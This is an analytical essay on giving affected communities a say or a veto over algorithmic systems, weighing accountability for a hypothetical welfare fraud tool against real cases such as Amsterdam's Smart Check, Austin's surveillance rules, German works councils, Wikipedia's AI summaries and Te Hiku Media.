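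An average of 80% could hide a lot of disagreement. The average would be 80% if nine-tenths of the participants agreed with the rules 85% of the time and the other tenth agreed only 35% of the time. Participants also had to read English, which excluded many people OpenAI's models serve in other languages. Those people may be the first to notice when a rule works badly in their language.

A sample of the public makes more sense for a general chatbot than for the fraud tool, because so many people use or are affected by a chatbot that Goodin's "virtually everyone" is almost literally true. But a particular rule may still harm only a few people. If a model handles questions about a rare disability badly, a random sample of 1,000 people might include nobody who has it.

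In both projects, the company kept the final say. Participants couldn't require Anthropic to train its commercial models on their constitution, or appeal when OpenAI declined a change. OpenAI calls this work collective alignment, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* accurately describes it as a "public feedback mechanism", which is consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

Whether consultation is enough depends on why the company should consult the public. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) explains that the case for involving the public in a model's values, like the case for community authority, can rest on results or on legitimacy. A good survey can improve results even if the company has the last word. But if imposing values on people is wrong in itself, consultation isn't enough, because the company still imposes its choice of which answers to adopt.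 Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that participation organised by private companies can't stand in for democratic politics, in which decision-makers are accountable to citizens as holders of rights.

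## Who answers for a wrong decision, and who has time to review it?

A cleaner in the invented city applies for a benefit. One cleaning company has just taken over another, and both reported her wages for the same month. The fraud tool counts the wages twice and flags her. The reviewer mistakes the second report for hidden income and refuses her claim.

Her next step depends on whether she was refused by the caseworker or by a panel of nine claimants that votes on every flag. Styles and colleagues leave open whether communities should decide individual cases, so the panel is a test of the idea, not a settled proposal. The table applies to a city that already has an appeals system for its staff's decisions.

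| | The caseworker decides | A claimants' panel decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom can she question? | The caseworker named in the letter | The chair, who may have voted to pay her |
| Who must give reasons? | The caseworker | The panel, whose members may disagree about them |
| Who can reverse the refusal? | An appeals officer, then a court | Whoever the city gives that power |
| Who pays if it was wrong? | The city | The city, although it didn't make the decision |

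A panel can find it hard to give reasons for its decision. Suppose it refuses to pay the cleaner by five votes to four. Three of the five think she hid wages, the other two think she sent her form in late, and the four who voted to pay her reject both charges. She loses even though most members reject each reason for refusing her. The panel could avoid this by voting on each charge separately, which would clear her of hiding wages by six to three and of lateness by seven to two.

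A caseworker can give a single set of reasons for a decision, but they may not be the real ones. Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who doesn't understand the basis of an algorithm's recommendation can only rationalise it afterwards. They also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Having a human sign the refusal letter might therefore make a refusal more acceptable to people without making it more accurate.

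Under either arrangement, the city can pay the cleaner what it owes her, but that won't get her home back if she has already lost it. Ji calls for "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that a failed AI-mediated decision closed off. For the cleaner, that might include help finding somewhere to live.

### Impartial decisions and private files

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents whose welfare payments the city had stopped or planned to stop. Caseworkers who doubted that recipients were eligible discussed it with them, then made a recommendation to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, recipients had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. Recipients could appear in person only at a hearing held after the payments had stopped.

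The Court ruled that a hearing had to come before payments stopped, because stopping them could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live" during the dispute. Recipients must get notice of the reasons and be allowed to speak for themselves, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must explain the result and the evidence for it. They must also be impartial and cannot have taken part in the decision under review.

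Defenders of the designated reviewer can use most of this, since it describes a person whom the applicant can face and answer. But it also means that the caseworker can't be the cleaner's only safeguard, because somebody else has to hear the challenge to her refusal. The ruling has limits too. It covered people who were already receiving welfare, so it didn't settle what a city owes a first-time applicant. And although a hearing could correct the cleaner's wages, she can't cross-examine a fraud score. (In Europe, the GDPR's right to contest a decision might help her, but only against a solely automated one.)

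Neighbours may find it harder to be impartial. The panel could include the cleaner's landlord, her former husband or somebody who wanted her job. The city could require members to step aside when they know the applicant. Caseworkers have interests as well, especially if their managers reward them for refusing claims.

In Switzerland, an immigrant's municipality decides whether they become a citizen. Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* covers about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. At first, about 79% of them let citizens vote on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at a public meeting. In 2003 the Federal Court ruled out secret ballots, because rejected applicants have a right to appeal and voters in a secret ballot give no reasons that an applicant could challenge. After this and later rulings, about 600 municipalities had to hand the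 decisions to elected politicians.

Naturalisation rates then rose by about 60%. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so immigrants couldn't have timed theirs to benefit. The increase was larger for more marginalised groups, such as people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia. Interviews with municipal officials suggested that rates rose because politicians had to justify a rejection publicly and a court could overturn it.

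The Swiss evidence supports making decision-makers give reasons that a court can check, which a city could require of a claimants' panel. It doesn't show that one reviewer is better than several, because the politicians also voted as a group. Claimants might also judge another claimant more sympathetically than Swiss citizens judged foreigners.

In *Seattle Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that gave neighbours a veto. Seattle allowed a charitable home for old people in one residential district only if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet consented. A trust wanted to replace its home for about 14 people with one for 30, and the city refused a permit solely because the trust hadn't obtained those consents. The Court objected that the neighbours had no standard to follow, that nobody could review their refusal, and that they could withhold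 consent "for selfish reasons".

The justices didn't decide whether Seattle could have excluded such homes through a general zoning law. They distinguished an earlier case that let neighbours block billboards because billboards were liable to harm the district. The reasoning suggests a useful distinction for fraud tools, though property law from the 1920s doesn't govern them. A neighbours' veto over one woman's claim looks much like the veto in Seattle. A claimants' veto over a tool that may harm all of them is closer to the billboard rule, particularly if the claimants have to follow published standards.

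Privacy is another reason to treat the two kinds of veto differently. In the few Swiss municipalities that used secret ballots, voters received official leaflets describing each applicant for citizenship. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) found that an applicant's country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic. The leaflets gave a whole town information about the applicants that prejudiced voters could use against them.

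A benefit file may contain payslips, rent arrears and details of an illness. If nine panel members each read all 1,000 flagged files, people will read a stranger's or a neighbour's file 9,000 times a year instead of 1,000. Removing names won't do much to hide someone's identity if everybody knows which cleaner has just changed employers. The city could use a panel from another district, but its members might not know about the takeover, and local knowledge was one reason for having a panel. A board that sets the tool's threshold has less need for private files because it can work mostly from totals.

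### The moral crumple zone

Critics of designating a reviewer object that the reviewer can be too easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A person becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

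One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew responded badly. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known about the icing problem before the crash and had begun replacing the tubes on other planes.

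The rules for certifying autopilots encourage blaming the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. American regulations also make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though software controls most of the flight.

A city could treat its fraud tool in the same way. If the tool counts as safe because a caseworker checks every flag, every wrong refusal becomes her mistake. She did misread the cleaner's file, but she didn't design a tool that counts duplicate wage reports or decide how long she would have to check each flag. Green objects that oversight rules shift blame to junior staff in this way. Blaming her may shield the people who designed, bought or deployed the tool, and Crootof and colleagues point out that some of them may have been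 better able to prevent the harm.

However, Elish doesn't think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer and not the technicians, who had no way of seeing the fault. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish expects people to blame operators mainly right after a highly publicised accident. She also studies perceived blame rather than legal liability.

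Mistakes in a benefit office are usually discovered slowly, so long inquiries may identify the people responsible, as Australia's anti-corruption commission did after Robodebt. The caseworker is probably at more risk of blame before anyone notices the pattern, when each wrong refusal looks like an isolated mistake.

### The problem of many hands

Giving the decision to a community board creates a different difficulty, the "problem of many hands", which Thompson (2014) discusses in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the results.

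Suppose a board of nine claimants approves the fraud tool by seven votes to two, and the tool then counts people's wages twice. The vendor had tested it only on applicants with one employer. The department passed on the test results without mentioning this, and the board trusted the department. Each of the seven can also say that the tool would still have passed, six to three, if they had voted no. If the vote had been five to four, any one of the five could have stopped it. A larger majority therefore gives each member a better excuse.

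The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. The fraud tool looks more like a case of fragmented responsibility. The vendor can answer for the tests, the department for what it left out and the board for what it didn't ask, but nobody answers to the cleaner for the whole outcome.

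She could blame the board as a body. Thompson objects that if only the organisation is responsible, all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, including the two who voted against the tool. Suing the members individually would do her little good, because claimants have little money, and the risk of being sued would deter others from serving. The city would therefore have to pay for a decision it may have opposed, which would give it a reason to demand its own veto.

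Many people also contribute to decisions made by the council or the department, so none of this shows that either should decide instead. Thompson's remedy could work for any of these bodies. After a failure, independent investigators should separate individual mistakes from structural faults in the organisation. The organisation should then name particular people to watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. If these overseers fail to do this, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the next failure.

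He criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for avoiding individual blame. The commission complained in its report that "information was not shared" but didn't identify who had failed to share it, so nobody could tell which jobs needed to change. In the invented city, a named official could be required to study overrides and appeals every month and report any pattern to the board. The board would record how each member voted and why.

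### The hours that review takes

If each flag takes twenty minutes to review, 1,000 flags a year take one caseworker about 333 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. If all nine members of a panel read every file, they need 3,000 hours in total, or more than six hours a week each, before they discuss anything. Paying them 25 dollars an hour would cost the city 75,000 dollars a year.

The caseworker doesn't control whether she gets twenty minutes for each person. If the city lowers the threshold and flags 2,000 people without hiring anyone, she has ten. At four minutes each, the average for staff in the Los Angeles court study, she could get through 1,000 files in 67 hours, and the city could still claim that a person had reviewed every flag. It is unfair to hold her responsible for a mistake that she would have caught with more time.

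A community body could also review only some of the decisions. Suppose the caseworker refuses 400 of the 1,000 flagged applicants, 60 of them wrongly. Forty people appeal, including 15 of those 60.

| What the community body does | Person-hours a year | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine members read every file | 3,000 | Mistakes that most of them share |
| Nine members read 100 files chosen at random | 300 | About nine in ten wrong refusals |
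| Three members hear 40 appeals, at an hour each | 120 | The 45 wrongly refused people who don't appeal |
| Nine members study the totals for two hours each quarter | 72 | Mistakes that cancel out |

A random sample is good at finding common mistakes but often misses rare ones. If ten flagged applicants have the cleaner's problem, there is about a 35% chance that the 100 files will include none of them.

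An appeals panel reviews the decisions that people challenge, but a decision that nobody challenges may still be wrong. In *Goldberg*, New York City argued that holding hearings only after payments ended saved time and money, because most people didn't challenge the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the "very burdensome caseloads" of some welfare departments and allowed the hearings to be informal, but required them before payments ended. It quoted an article saying that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people who weren't entitled to the money. The majority conceded that the state probably couldn't recover those payments, but thought that wrongly cutting off an eligible person was worse.

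Totals are the cheapest to review, but if the caseworker also wrongly pays 60 dishonest applicants, the number of refusals will look exactly right.

The city could have the caseworker read every file and use all three quicker checks. This would take 825 person-hours, little more than a quarter of the time the full panel needs. Even if the appeals panel corrected all 15 wrong refusals that reached it, and the sample caught four or five more, about 40 people would still go without their money. Most of them could get it only if the office looked for similar cases whenever it found a mistake. If 30 of the 40 had their wages counted twice, the cleaner's appeal could help all 30, provided somebody had a duty to search for them.

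### Where the accountability argument applies

For case decisions, the accountability argument favours the caseworker. The cleaner can confront her, an appeals officer can reverse her decision, and fewer people have to read the file. But the argument holds only if she has enough time and real power to override the tool, and if someone else hears the appeal.

The caseworker doesn't control system decisions such as the threshold and staffing, so holding her responsible for them would make her a moral crumple zone. The practical objections to a group are also much weaker for these decisions, because a board that votes on the threshold a few times a year needs to see few private files and has no queue of applicants.

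A defender could propose a single named official for system decisions too, such as the head of the department. This person would have the necessary control, and the city could dismiss them if the tool did harm. That would largely avoid the problem of many hands, but the official would answer to the mayor or the council, and the cleaner could not hold them to account directly. The official also doesn't have to hold all the power. A claimants' board could have a veto, and the official could be required to bring it the evidence and face dismissal for hiding any. The community can therefore have authority over the tool while responsibility stays clear, as long as the city decides beforehand who must explain the board's decisions and who can overturn them.

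## What happened where affected people were given a say or a veto

The claimants' board in the invented city has few real counterparts. Officials and companies that involve affected people in decisions about an algorithm usually ask for their views but make the final decision themselves. Most of the groups that can stop a system, such as works councils in Germany, had that power before AI became a concern.

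### Consultation in Austin and San José

In Austin, Texas, Measure led "Communities in the Loop", a series of meetings about the city's use of AI, with the city government and the Austin AI Alliance. Styles and colleagues count about 409 residents at five meetings in 2025 and 2026, an average of about 80 per meeting. The City of Austin (2025) announced only three public sessions, so the other two may have been private or added later. The November 19, 2025 meeting consisted of an overview of the city's work with AI, an introductory lesson and a listening session.

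Styles and colleagues call the participants "cogovernors" and say their proximity to harm gave them standing to define what oversight means. Measure turned the participants' comments into public briefs, which Styles and colleagues say "directly informed municipal AI policy recommendations". In its announcement, the city described a more modest role, inviting residents to share their perspectives and help shape how it uses AI.

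The meetings were part of Austin's promise to the Open Government Partnership, an international network of governments and civil society groups. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Explore and establish a process for AI accountability*, the city would "co-create, test, and deploy" a framework for assessing AI tools before buying them. Residents would get a way to report errors and bias, and the city would have procedures for investigating their reports. The promise did not include a resident vote on any tool. A cogovernor who wanted the city to drop one could have said so at a meeting or filed a report, but the city would have made the decision, an arrangement that counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

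The city planned to finish developing the framework by October 2025 and put it into operation by December. If it kept to that schedule, the November session came too late to influence the design, though residents may have had more influence if the schedule slipped. In *Inception Report*, Port, the partnership's local evaluator, had marked it "unclear" whether anyone could verify that the city had kept its promise, and had asked for more specific objectives. The whole commitment runs until December 2026, and the Open Government Partnership's *Austin, United States* lists it as one of three the city is still implementing.

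Austin has meanwhile adopted other rules. Austin Monitor's *Council looks to expand AI policies, examine energy and water needs* (2025) describes a resolution requiring audits and human oversight of AI decisions that affect city employees and operations. The council passed it unanimously that April. On December 23, the city's chief information officer reported on how staff would carry out the resolution. Hoodline's *Austin Requires Human Oversight For City AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, quotes her report as requiring "human review and oversight" for every use of AI. The city would also keep a public register of its AI systems and publish audit findings that aren't confidential.

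Five weeks after inviting the community to take part, Austin announced that it would require a human in the loop. Residents at the November session can't have originated that requirement, because it was already in the April resolution. Laake (2025), in *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055*, credits city departments and two technology boards, among others, but doesn't name Measure. The briefs may still have influenced other parts of the policy. The organisers could show this by listing what residents asked for and what the city accepted and refused.

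City workers got a more definite promise than the 409 residents, who have no guarantee of being consulted about the next tool. Before AI eliminates or significantly changes jobs, the city must notify the employees and consult their unions. One union, AFSCME Local 1624, had worked with council offices on the resolution. This is also consultation, but the union knows what it can demand and when.

Measure's newer pilot gives participants more control over a much smaller decision. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, is paying for thirteen community organisations to plan their own projects on Measure's platform. A team discusses a problem with a facilitator, and the platform's AI combines the discussion with outside data into a draft. The team checks the draft for faults, and the AI revises it before the team can use it. City agencies can't overrule the team, but they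 also aren't using the AI to make decisions about the team's members.

The results were incomplete in June 2026, but they could eventually show whether teams find faults in AI-written text. To support the case against a lone reviewer, Measure would also have to give the same drafts to one person from each organisation and count the additional faults the rest of the team finds.

In San José, California, consultation more clearly changed a system. The city was testing AI that detects objects on its roads, including potholes, trash, graffiti and homeless people's encampments. It surveyed residents, attended neighbourhood meetings and talked with groups including the Lived Experience Advisory Board of Silicon Valley. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the city then removed encampment and graffiti detection from the test because of privacy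 concerns.

The coalition, a network of government agencies, wrote the handbook partly to persuade officials that engagement is worthwhile, so it had reason to choose a successful example. Still, residents changed the tool's purpose without having a veto, which a caseworker or road inspector reviewing individual outputs could not have done. The city was running a pilot and could drop two features easily, which probably helped. According to the handbook, engagement on one initiative usually takes two to six months.

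### Amsterdam's welfare tool

Amsterdam's Smart Check closely resembled the invented city's fraud tool. It scored welfare applications for possible errors or fraud, and a caseworker investigated the ones it flagged. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the city's documents and reconstructed the project in a 2025 investigation.

The city had tried hard to build a fair tool. It chose a model whose scores staff could explain, left out nationality, hired outside consultants and tested for bias. It also presented the plan to its Participation Council, a fifteen-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The members objected to using the tool at all. They could advise the city on welfare policy but couldn't block it, and the city went ahead.

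The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. Its developers had trained it on past investigations, so it could have learned from caseworkers' choices about whom to suspect. They weighted the training cases differently, and the gap shrank in tests. In 2023 the city tried the tool on real applications, and this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It would also have led to more investigations, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed one.

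The city ended the project in late 2023, after spending about 500,000 euros, not counting consultants' fees. If the Participation Council had held a veto before the pilot, the city could have saved some of that money and spared the applicants whom the tool wrongly flagged. But the pilot's results, more than the council's objections, persuaded the city to stop. The council also could not have predicted that the corrected model would treat women and Dutch nationals worse, which the city discovered by counting errors for each group.

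A veto would also have prevented the pilot that produced this evidence. The city could perhaps have respected a veto and still gathered the evidence if the council had allowed a trial that scored applications without showing caseworkers the results. The invented city could run the same kind of trial with its own tool. Ending Smart Check did not guarantee fair treatment either, because Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate.

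### Resident boards and elected councils

Several Californian cities send proposals for surveillance technology to a board of residents before the city council votes. Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after protests over a planned surveillance centre that would have combined camera feeds and other data. The mayor and the eight council members each choose one of the commission's nine members. Under a 2018 ordinance, a department must submit a report on the technology's effects and a policy for its use. The commission can recommend that the council approve, change or reject the proposal.

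The council has sometimes done what privacy advocates wanted, as in 2019, when it banned the city's own use of facial recognition. In October 2025, the commission recommended against a contract of about two million dollars with Flock Safety, whose cameras read car licence plates. The council approved the contract anyway in December, by seven votes to one, with added limits on sharing the data. The commission delayed the contract and gave opponents a public forum, but it couldn't stop a project that the council wanted.

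Other cities' rules state the limits of such boards explicitly. In Berkeley, the city manager can proceed with a policy on surveillance technology even if the Police Review Commission opposes it or fails to act, though the council must still approve it. FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* reports that a new resident commission in Pflugerville, a small city near Austin, will review proposed technology and make recommendations. The council appoints the commission's members and makes the final decision.

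Reviewing the surveillance technology a city already owns can take years. San Diego's *O-21762* records that the city originally allowed one year before existing technology would need council authorisation, following review by its Privacy Advisory Board. In August 2023, the council extended this to four years. Departments could keep using the technology in the meantime, so the delay hardly affected them.

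Austin's version, which has an elected council but no resident board, grew partly out of a dispute over security cameras in parks. From 2022 to August 2025, the city tried camera trailers in parks where thieves were breaking into cars. It then considered a five-year contract with another company, LiveView Technologies, worth up to $2 million. Residents protested against AI surveillance, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council removes agenda item to vote on AI security cameras* describes them celebrating a "temporary victory" when the council took the contract off its agenda.

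The protesters had no seats or veto, but they helped delay the purchase, probably more effectively than many advisory boards could have. The delay may have harmed other park users. Car burglaries had fallen by more than half while the earlier cameras were in place, and one council member said they rose again immediately at a park in her district after the cameras were removed. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall the cameras caused, but most of these cases offer even less evidence.

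The protesters may also have been partly wrong about the system. GovTech's *Austin Weighs Pause of IT Consolidation, Adopts Surveillance Rules* reports that, according to city documents, the system would not use facial recognition, record sound or analyse footage autonomously. Protesters could reasonably doubt that the city would keep to these limits, since a later contract or software update could add features.

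FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework* (2026) reports that the council unanimously backed new rules on February 5, 2026, and that the contract came off the agenda for a second time. Y'ALL, City Hall's *Item 29* (2026) records that the council passed the resulting ordinance on April 23 by ten to none, with one member absent. The "TRUST" in its name stands for Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology.

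A draft of the February resolution, Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), sets out who would decide what:

| Decision | Who makes it | What residents can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a new technology risky enough to need a council vote? | The city manager's staff, after consulting the security chief and city lawyers | Read the staff's assessment |
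| May a department buy it or use it in a new way? | The council, if the risk is more than minimal | Read the proposed policy and lobby the council |
| May a department keep using something it already has? | The city manager | Read the approved policy |
| May a department use it in an emergency? | The city manager, who reports to the council afterwards | Read the report, once it is public |
| Has somebody broken the rules? | The city, through a complaints process | Use any complaints process that the city opens to them |

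Residents therefore get information and can try to influence their elected representatives, but they do not make any decision themselves. The staff's power over the first question matters most, because if they find "no or minimal risks", no council vote is needed. The draft limits this power by listing ten warning signs that weigh strongly against such a finding, such as the technology collecting data disproportionately about a particular group.

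Residents could have more effective influence if they had more time to read the documents. The draft required staff to publish them two weeks before a vote. In *Item 29*, Vela, the council member behind the ordinance, proposed four weeks, arguing that the public needed longer to understand complicated technology. He also wanted the city manager to report emergency uses within 60 days instead of 120. City Cast Austin confirms that the final version requires four weeks' notice.

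The ordinance might not cover the invented city's fraud tool. The draft resolution exempts case management systems and standard business software, and a vendor could try to sell the tool as either. UT Austin's *Ethics First* (2026) also notes that a Texas law, House Bill 149, limits how local governments can regulate AI systems and the companies that develop them. Even a residents' board with a veto over the city's own purchases could have little power over software used by private landlords or employers.

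### Works councils and binding agreement

German employees can elect a works council to represent them to their employer. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This means the employer can't listen to the council's objections and then switch the system on anyway.

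The courts interpret "designed to monitor" to include any system that can monitor employees, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. A program that records which caseworker handled each file, and how quickly, could therefore qualify. If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision replaces their agreement. The works council can also ask a labour court to stop an employer who goes ahead without an agreement or a committee decision. Power is shared, because the committee can approve a system over the works council's objections.

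In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023), Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady studied call centres in Germany and Norway, where software can record and score almost everything an employee does. Worker representatives used co-determination and data protection rights to limit how managers monitored and disciplined individuals. The employers still used the software, but under negotiated conditions. The study is good evidence that representatives can apply such rights to algorithmic systems. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because the evidence is a detailed account of a few companies with established worker representation.

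The right also has gaps, because the law gives works councils power over particular subjects and not over AI as such. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The employees used it voluntarily, through a web browser and their own accounts, and the employer couldn't see what they did there. The court found that this gave the employer no means of monitoring them, so the council had no right of co-determination under no. 6.

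Works councils also need expertise to use their power. A 2021 German reform made it easier for them to hire an outside expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. A claimants' board with a veto but no budget for experts would be weaker than it looked, because it would have to rely on the vendor's explanation of the system. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, although most large ones do.

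The law protects employees, whose interests can conflict with those of the people they make decisions about. German public offices have staff councils, which have similar rights under separate laws. Suppose the invented city counts each caseworker's refusals by type of applicant, to find out whether any caseworker treats shift workers unfairly. A staff council might reasonably resist the count as monitoring, but it would then be using one affected community's binding power to block a safeguard for another.

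### Wikipedia's editors

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers and software, planned a two-week trial of AI-generated article summaries in June 2025. Readers on mobile phones who had opted in would see a short summary, marked as unverified, at the top of some articles. The foundation wanted to make difficult articles easier to understand.

Volunteer editors objected almost unanimously when the Wikimedia Foundation announced a trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles. One reply was "Yuck". Editors feared that errors in such a prominent place would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability, and that readers would see text no editor had written or could easily correct. 404 Media reported that the foundation paused the trial within days and said it wouldn't introduce such summaries without involving editors.

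The editors had no formal vote on the experiment. They had power because Wikipedia depends on their unpaid work, which they could withdraw. Welfare claimants have no comparable leverage, since a claimant who refuses to deal with the benefit office mainly hurts herself. To give claimants the same influence, a city would have to write it into law.

Wikipedia's editors do govern its content. In August 2025, editors of the English-language edition adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete articles that show clear signs of having been generated by AI and not reviewed by a person. They didn't need the Wikimedia Foundation's approval.

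The editors got the summaries stopped quickly, which meant that nobody learned whether they would have helped. Readers who struggle with technical articles had as much at stake as the editors, but few of them would have known about the discussion. The editors may have been right about the effect on the encyclopedia's quality, but their success is little evidence of what Wikipedia's much larger community of readers wanted.

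### Te Hiku Media's control of its data

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five iwi, or tribal nations, in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018, it asked speakers of the Māori language to record themselves reading sentences. About 2,500 people provided more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to train software that turns spoken Māori into text.

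Te Hiku decides who can use the recordings. Under its licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the recordings and any use must benefit Māori people, much as the CARE principles would require. Te Hiku turned down a company that offered to pay for recordings. Unlike the residents in Austin, it built its own system, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to change one.

The project also shows that a community with authority may want more AI. Most disputes begin when an agency has bought something, whereas Te Hiku used its control to build a tool that large companies had little commercial reason to make well. It later reported that the software transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show what would have happened to the language if Te Hiku had sold the data.

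Te Hiku could control only its own archive. In 2022, OpenAI released a speech recognition model, Whisper, whose training data included 1,381 hours of Māori audio. Te Hiku criticised this as another case of colonisation and asked where the audio had come from and who had agreed to its use. Even if a community refuses to license its recordings, a company can still train a model on other recordings of its language from the web. Claimants in the invented city would have the same problem if they withheld their files and the vendor trained the fraud tool on files from another city.

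### Did binding power make more difference than advice?

The most direct comparison is between what each group could do and what happened to the system.

| Case | Power | What happened | What the evidence measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin's meetings | Consultation | The city adopted human review, which it had already planned | Attendance |
| San José's road cameras | Consultation | The city dropped two uses from the test | Changes to the plan |
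| Austin's park cameras | Protest | The council twice took the contract off its agenda | Burglaries during the earlier camera pilot |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Advice | The city overruled the objections, then stopped after its own pilot | Wrong flags by group |
| Oakland's plate readers | Advice before a council vote | The council approved the contract with added limits | The council's decision |
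| German call centres | Binding co-determination | Agreements limited how managers monitored workers | Negotiated terms |
| Wikipedia's summaries | Practical power to refuse | The foundation stopped the trial | Editors' reactions |
| Te Hiku's recordings | Control of the data | Te Hiku built its own software | Accuracy of transcription |

Groups that could withhold their agreement, work or data all got much of what they wanted, while those that could only give their views had mixed results. This fits the case for community authority. The obvious explanation is that Amsterdam and Oakland could go ahead despite objections, whereas an employer who ignores a works council risks a court order.

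Advice worked best in San José, where officials hadn't committed themselves and could give residents what they asked for without giving up much. It failed in Oakland, where the council wanted the cameras and had a reason to accept the political damage. If that pattern is general, a veto makes the most difference when an agency is already determined to use a tool, which is also when the agency has the least reason to grant one.

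The time each arrangement took depended on whether people were trying to stop a system or agree on its terms. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped its trial within days. Austin's council took eleven weeks to turn its resolution into an ordinance and then required four weeks' notice before each vote. Oakland's contract passed about two months after the commission rejected it. German law sets no deadline for a works council and an employer to agree, so bargaining can delay a system for months. These figures aren't directly comparable, since Austin spent the eleven weeks writing its law only once, while the four weeks' notice applies to every new purchase.

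Delay can help or harm the same people. If the hypothetical city waits six months to introduce its fraud tool, applicants whom the tool would have wrongly flagged get their money on time. But if the city takes six months to replace a faulty tool because a board can't agree on the new settings, the old one keeps harming applicants. A veto over new tools protects applicants only in the first case, because in the second they would need the power to switch the old tool off.

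Eight cases can't establish that binding power caused the better results, even on a generous count. Suppose that all three groups with binding or practical power changed what happened, along with two of the other five, in San José and over Austin's parks. If power made no difference and the five successes fell at random among the eight cases, all three powerful groups would be among them about 18% of the time:

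(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (8 × 7 × 6) = 60 ÷ 336 ≈ 0.18

These cases are far from a random sample. Journalists reported the conflicts, and the organisers and agencies described their own successes. A works council that approved a harmful system, or a community veto that blocked a useful one, would be much less likely to attract attention.

These groups also had advantages that could explain their results without any formal power. Wikipedia's editors were already organised, understood the product and largely agreed with one another. Te Hiku had its own staff and the trust of people who speak the language. A veto wouldn't give a newly created board of benefit claimants any of these advantages.

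Most importantly, changing a system doesn't necessarily reduce the harm it does. Only Amsterdam counted wrongful flags among the people its tool scored, and it did so after overruling its advisers. Learning what a veto adds would require a rule change like Switzerland's, where court rulings made hundreds of municipalities change how they decided on citizenship at about the same time. A state could create one by giving claimants' boards a veto in a randomly chosen half of its benefit offices and an advisory role in the rest. After two years it could compare wrongful refusals, missed fraud and waiting times, including in the offices whose boards had rejected the tool.
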